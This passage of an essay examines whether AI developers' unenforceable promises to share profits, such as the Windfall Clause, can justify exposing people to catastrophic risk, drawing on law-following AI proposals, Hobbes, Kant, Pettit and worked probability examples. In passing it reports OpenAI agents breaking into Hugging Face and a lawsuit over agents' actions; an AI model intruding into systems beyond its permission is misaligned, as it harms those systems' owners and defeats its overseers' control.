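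A drawback of government ownership is that the government profits when the company does. Britain's boycott of Iranian oil, for example, served a company the British government mostly owned. A government with a large stake in an AI developer might be reluctant to enforce a costly safety promise or to let a global charity take the profits. The company could encourage that reluctance by paying generous dividends just before elections.

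Sharing the money with citizens gives voters a reason to defend it, but this protection is unreliable. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

### AI trained to obey the law over its owner

A company that defies a court needs people to move the assets, falsify the accounts or burn the records. If AI does this work, an obvious safeguard is AI that refuses to do it. O'Keefe, the Windfall Clause's main author, has said that Leike's critique of the clause helped inspire his thinking on this.

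In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe's earlier *Law-Following AI 1* specifies that such a system follows the law as if it were a human bound by it, whether or not its owner wants it to. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the proposal borrows from the law on human agents, under which an employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still guilty. This stops employers from profiting by delegating their crimes. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power. That would restore some of the resistance to improper orders that is lost when AI replaces officials who might refuse them.

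The company trains the AI, so it could train a second version that obeys only the chief executive. To guard against this, Cotra proposes a law requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, maintain internal controls that make secret changes difficult, and undergo third-party audits. The safeguard would depend on the quality of the audits. It would also require better training methods than developers have now, judging by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

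Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would do little to stop a company from escaping its commitments by lawful means. Breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and courts often let a company pay damages instead of doing what it promised. The AI could refuse to bribe a judge and still spend years looking for loopholes in the Windfall Clause, which was Leike's worry. It could also help the company lobby for a more favorable law.

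The law itself may fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that conduct harmless from one person may do damage when huge numbers of AI agents copy it, and that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. Even enthusiasts for law-following AI are cautious about it, with O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describing it as "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

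### Property also depends on courts

Protecting an owner is easier for courts than making a powerful company pay, so transferring property to a trust in advance helps, but it still requires courts and a government willing to back them. A trust owns shares because a register names it as the owner and a court would correct the register if the company altered it. The trust's bank account and land depend on the same protection. Similarly, an auditor can enter a data centre only if somebody will make the company grant access.

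North and Weingast mention a case in which ownership did not protect an organization's wealth. The Knights Templar, a religious order, had long acted as bankers to the French crown. They already held their property and did not need to sue anyone for it, but in 1307 Philip IV had the order's members in France arrested and confiscated its wealth. Philip could not reach their lands in other kingdoms, and the king of Portugal gave the lands there to a new order that he founded in 1319. An endowment spread over several countries would likewise be safest where the local government had its own reasons to protect it.

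## Whether only outside enforcement can justify exposing people to risk

The heads of several AI companies have said that the technology could cause human extinction, and they keep developing it because of the good they expect it to do. A promise to share the benefits helps them answer people who would otherwise bear the danger and get nothing for it. But if nobody can make a company keep that promise, it may be no answer at all. In steps, the argument is:

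1. Imposing a serious risk on people requires a justification that each of them could accept.
2. A promised share of the benefits can supply this justification only if delivery does not depend on the developer's will.
3. A company that rivals the state controls whether it delivers.
4. Its promise therefore does nothing to justify the risk.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument about AI. Its parts come from different writers, most of whom were making a different point.

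The first premise has the most support. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI's models might endanger. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody can justify imposing a significant risk without a matching benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), at Google DeepMind, argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They mention only briefly that developers might owe something to the people they put at risk, and rely mainly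 on other grounds, such as human rights and global inequality.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning come closest to the third premise. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, they share the worry of O'Keefe and colleagues that a company rich enough to owe money under the Windfall Clause could escape it. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they add that the people who control AI may by then be too powerful to tax. They conclude that governments should spread ownership and skills early, but do not discuss whether the risk is justified. The second premise comes from much older political philosophy.

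### What each person could accept

The first premise cannot require everyone's actual agreement. Häggström points out that large engineering projects would stop if each person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. The premise cannot forbid every risk either, since anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians in some danger. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have only sketched which risks are compatible with people's rights.

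In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, but that this right gives way if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because a pedestrian endangered by cars also gains from the buses, ambulances and deliveries that use the same roads. AI would have to pass it even for the two billion people who, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, have no internet access.

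Hansson's condition applies to each person separately. Utilitarians would add up gains and losses across everyone, and the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that this lets a large enough gain to one person justify a loss to any other. A developer would then owe nothing in particular to a farmer in Malawi as long as other people gained enough. Under Hansson's condition, the farmer must also benefit overall, so a developer that expects to sell her nothing may need to promise her something.

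### Hobbes, Kant and Pettit on relying on someone's word

Thomas Hobbes wrote in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651) that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He also warned that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will follow. With AI, the public performs first by living through the dangerous years, and the developer shares its profits afterwards only if it chooses to.

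Hobbes supports the argument less than his famous line suggests. He thought that once one side had kept its part of an agreement, the other was obliged to keep its own, and that breaking faith was foolish because nobody would knowingly accept a promise-breaker as an ally. A dominant company might not need allies. On the other hand, Hobbes says that people follow rules such as justice and mercy when they have the will to and can do so safely. A company that nobody could threaten could pay safely, so whether it paid would depend on its will, which is the objection raised in the second premise.

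As Ripstein explains in *Force and Freedom* (2009), Immanuel Kant argues that a world without public law is defective even if everyone means well. People cannot impose obligations on others by their own decision alone. They have no assurance that others will respect their rights in return, and nobody has the authority to settle honest disagreements about what those rights are. A well-meaning company might believe that free chatbot subscriptions fulfilled its promise to benefit humanity. People who had expected money would disagree, and the company would be judging its own case. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this complaint about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, which the companies write and then interpret when they assess their own compliance.

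Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the second premise its strongest support. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By this reasoning, people who lived on a dominant company's payments would be at its mercy even if it paid them on time every year. Huang and Manning describe a similar future, in which people depend on a basic income and hope that nobody cuts it.

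Hobbes objects to unreliability and Pettit to dependence, so a company that always paid would meet Hobbes's objection but not Pettit's. Dependence does not make a benefit worthless, however. A patient whose life depends on a drug that only one company makes has good reason both to resent the company's power and to take the drug. Pettit explains why people should want outside enforcement, but he does not show that a promise without it counts for nothing.

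### What a doubtful promise is worth

People often accept promises that might be broken, and they usually weigh them by how likely they are to be kept. A worker may take a job partly for a bonus that the firm could withhold. If this is reasonable, the second premise is too strict, and both the size of the benefit and the chance of receiving it matter.

Suppose a risk costs a person 1 unit, meaning that she would want a benefit worth at least 1 unit before accepting it. The developer promises her a benefit worth 2 units. If q is the chance of delivery, the promise is worth 2q, and she comes out ahead when

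2q > 1, or q > 0.5.

The promise just offsets the risk to her if it has a 50% chance of being kept. If a forecaster puts the chance at 90%, the promise seems to be worth 1.8 units, comfortably more than is needed to offset the risk.

The 90% may be an average over very different outcomes, however. Say the company has a one-in-eight chance of becoming dominant. If it does not, it will certainly keep its word, because courts can still make it do so. If it does, the chance falls to 20%. The average is

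7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.9.

A promise to share extreme profits pays out only if the company makes extreme profits. If those profits would also make it dominant, nothing falls due in the other seven outcomes out of eight. For the promise to be worth 2 units on average if the company were certain to keep it, it has to offer 16 units in the one outcome where it applies. Its actual value is then

1/8 × 0.2 × 16 = 0.4.

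The person is worse off by 0.6 units. The forecaster's 90% estimate was correct but useless to her, because most of that probability came from outcomes in which the company owed her nothing.

Many promises fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of the promised value that is due if the company becomes dominant. The promise is then worth 2 × (1 − s + 0.2s), or 2 − 1.6s.

| Share of the value due if the company is dominant | Worth of the promise | Gain or loss after the risk |
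|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 62.5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The Windfall Clause belongs near the bottom of the table because almost all the money it could raise would come from a company with enormous profits. A transfer of shares made while the company is still small belongs nearer the top.

This also answers an objection that Huang and Manning raise. They think governments would probably break up, regulate or nationalise a company before it triggered the Clause, as the United States did with the Bell telephone system, whose revenue never reached 2% of American GDP. But a low chance of dominance does not make up for poor delivery. If the chance were one in 80, the promise would have to offer 160 units in that outcome to be worth 2 on average, and at 20% delivery it would still be worth only 0.4.

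A developer could try to make up for doubt about delivery by promising more. If the chance of delivery were 20%, a promise of more than 5 units would cover the risk. But a larger promise costs more to keep, which makes the developer more likely to break it, by the inequality for profitable breach. If the developer promised 6 units and this lowered the chance of delivery to 10%, the promise would be worth 0.6 units, too little to cover the risk.

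Nobody can measure the 20%, because no AI developer has yet been dominant. The nearest evidence concerns promises that are much easier to keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their pledges. The scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI and averaged 53%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so the scores are not probabilities, but they show that companies differ greatly even on promises that are easy to keep.

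Any estimate will also be unreliable. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. This applies to forecasts of a company's honesty as well as of its technology, particularly when the company makes them. A person who needs better than a 50% chance would be sensible to insist on an estimate some margin above 50%.

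### Compensation without agreement

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people should not be free to harm others without their consent, provided they fully compensate the people they harm. If full compensation were always enough, a developer would not need consent or a contract signed in advance.

Nozick thought compensation was enough to justify exposing people to risk only in some cases, especially where finding and bargaining with everyone affected would be too expensive. Victims who die can't be compensated, and people would live in fear of some injuries, such as a broken arm, even if they knew the attacker would have to pay. Full compensation also only returns victims to where they were, so the other side keeps the entire gain, whereas victims who had been free to refuse would have bargained for part of it.

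AI fits Nozick's exception well, because no company could negotiate with eight billion people. But his limits on the exception also apply, because many people already fear what AI may do, and in the worst case nobody would be left to pay. A developer that wanted to rely on compensation would therefore have to pay people for being exposed to the risk, while they are alive.

If it did so in advance, the second premise would no longer be an obstacle, since money people have already received does not depend on the developer's later decisions. No company has paid nearly enough. The OpenAI Foundation committed $250 million in May 2026 to help workers and communities cope with AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). That is about three cents for each person alive.

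### Benefits that need no promise

Most people have gained from electricity, antibiotics and mobile phones without any inventor promising them a share of the profits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI makes medicine and other goods much cheaper, a developer might justify the risk by the benefits of its products, and the argument about promises would matter much less.

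Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary market access can satisfy people's claim to benefit, as long as prices do not exclude too many of them. They doubt that markets will be enough for AI, because using it requires electricity, internet connections and applications that suit local needs. Their test is whether a person can actually enjoy the benefit. About one in ten people live on less than $3 a day, and companies have little commercial reason to design products for them.

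They also give two examples of how much can depend on an inventor's choice. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect its business, and forceps came into general use only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the modern three-point seat belt. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and by the estimates Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, the design has saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States.

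Volvo could not have taken the seat belt back once every carmaker knew how to build one, and a vaccine maker cannot take back doses people have already received. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can raise the price or cut off a country at any time. AI models that people can download and run themselves are closer to the seat belt, although releasing them this way can also make dangerous abilities available to everyone.

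Nordhaus's 2% figure comes from an economy in which rivals copied most inventions and drove prices down. A company with no serious rivals could keep a much larger part of the value. Cheaper goods are therefore a good answer to the argument while AI companies compete, but a weaker one if a company has no serious rivals, which is the outcome where the promise of a share was supposed to help.

Taxes could also spread the benefits without any promise from the developer. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged billionaires in January 2026 to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth, warning that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". A tax requires a government that can still collect it and is willing to spend some of the revenue on people abroad.

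### Governments' unenforceable promises

Governments impose risks too, and often nobody can force them to keep their promises. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers who had paid into Social Security had no contractual right to their pensions, which Congress could still change. Americans still plan their retirement around the programme. If the lack of outside enforcement made a dominant company's promise worthless, it would seem to make the promise of a state pension worthless too.

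Hobbes and Kant both wanted a power that could make everyone else keep their word, and both left that power without a higher enforcer. Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects, so he cannot break one. Kant denied that subjects could use force to hold their ruler to his duties. Someone who relied on them alone might conclude that a company strong enough to replace the state had become the sovereign.

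Pettit gives a better answer. He accepts that a state can dominate its citizens and asks whether they have enough control over it, through elections, courts and public protest. Congress, for example, leaves pensions largely alone because millions of pensioners vote. The public cannot vote out a company's directors. People can only switch to another company, and if the company is dominant, there may be no other to switch to.

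The difference between companies and states mostly disappears for foreigners. An Indian farmer has no vote in American elections, so a promise from the US government to share AI's benefits with the world would leave her almost as dependent on somebody else's goodwill as a promise from OpenAI. Governments have also been willing to expose foreigners to risk without asking them. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some American physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still described further work on the question as "highly desirable". The US government had already carried out the test and offered the rest of the world nothing in return.

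The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that states will not be able to enforce such promises anyway. He thinks law, democracy and authoritarian rule all lack the means to hold AI's power to account, because an autonomous AI agent does not respond to threats and cannot go to prison. If he were right, no one's promise about AI could satisfy the second premise. But the companies that own the agents do respond to threats, and California is already suing OpenAI over what its agents did. Pope Leo XIV also worries about companies' power. His May 2026 encyclical observes that companies, rather than states, often control platforms, data and computing power (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Pope Leo XIV issues encyclical Magnifica humanitas*, 2026). He still calls for strong laws and independent oversight, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads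 as tech regulation as much as theology*.

Veitch is more persuasive when he points out that law can protect arbitrary power as well as limit it. Until the 1990s, English law generally allowed a husband to rape his wife without punishment, in a country that prided itself on the rule of law. A court that reliably enforced a developer's contract would not help people the contract left out. Outside enforcement makes a developer more likely to keep its commitments, but the terms still have to be fair.

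### Risks too large to pay for

Some people would reject any discussion of payment. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI's benefits could justify only a negligible risk of extinction, and suggest below 0.001% per century. Unlike a risky drug, which mainly endangers the patient who takes it, an AI disaster could affect everyone and would be permanent.

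Other people would accept far more risk. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

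A rough calculation suggests that shared profits could not pay for anything close to 2%. Suppose a company's profits reached 10% of today's world output of about $117 trillion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets, it would owe about 1.8% of world output, or 18% of its profits. (Huang and Manning's essay for the Collective Intelligence Project mistakenly gives 1.8% of profits.) Split equally, that comes to about $260 per person a year, which is worth $5,200 at 5% interest if paid forever.

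American transport officials value safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death they prevent. By that standard, $5,200 compensates someone for a one-in-2,500 chance of death, even if the money is certain to be paid. Aaronson's 2% is fifty times as high. Poorer people generally accept less money for the same risk because they need it more, and $260 would be nearly a quarter of a year's income for someone living on $3 a day. A much richer world would also have more to share. Still, to justify a risk of even 1%, a developer would have to rely mainly on benefits such as cures for fatal diseases.

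Those benefits matter much more to some people than to others. A dying woman of 80 may reasonably accept a much larger risk for a chance of a cure than a healthy man of 20, who has perhaps sixty years to lose and might get the same cure later from a slower, safer programme. A justification that each person could accept has to satisfy the young man too. It must also compare fast development with slow development, since the alternative to taking the risk now is seldom to give up the technology.

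### How much of the argument survives

An unenforceable promise can still partly justify exposing people to risk, because a 20% chance of a benefit is worth something. A developer may also be able to point to medicines, cheaper goods or money that people already have, and these don't become worthless just because the developer could later behave badly.

A developer does need outside enforcement if its case for exposing people to risk rests mainly on a promised share of extreme profits. A developer that cites a promised benefit should weight it by the chance of delivery in the outcomes where it falls due. For a share of extreme profits, those are mostly the outcomes in which courts and regulators are weakest. Without outside enforcement, the chance of delivery in those outcomes may well be below the break-even point, and the developer is poorly placed to vouch for its own future conduct. The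 enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. In the worked example, anything that raised the chance of delivery from 20% to above 50% would be enough.

Even a perfectly enforceable promise would justify a risk only if a fair share of the benefits could outweigh it for each person, and Häggström's demand for democratic consent would still apply. The claim that only outside enforcement can justify exposing people to risk also applies to governments that promise benefits to people who cannot vote for them. For AI developers, it adds a moral reason to the practical reasons for arranging enforcement early, because people are already bearing the risk.
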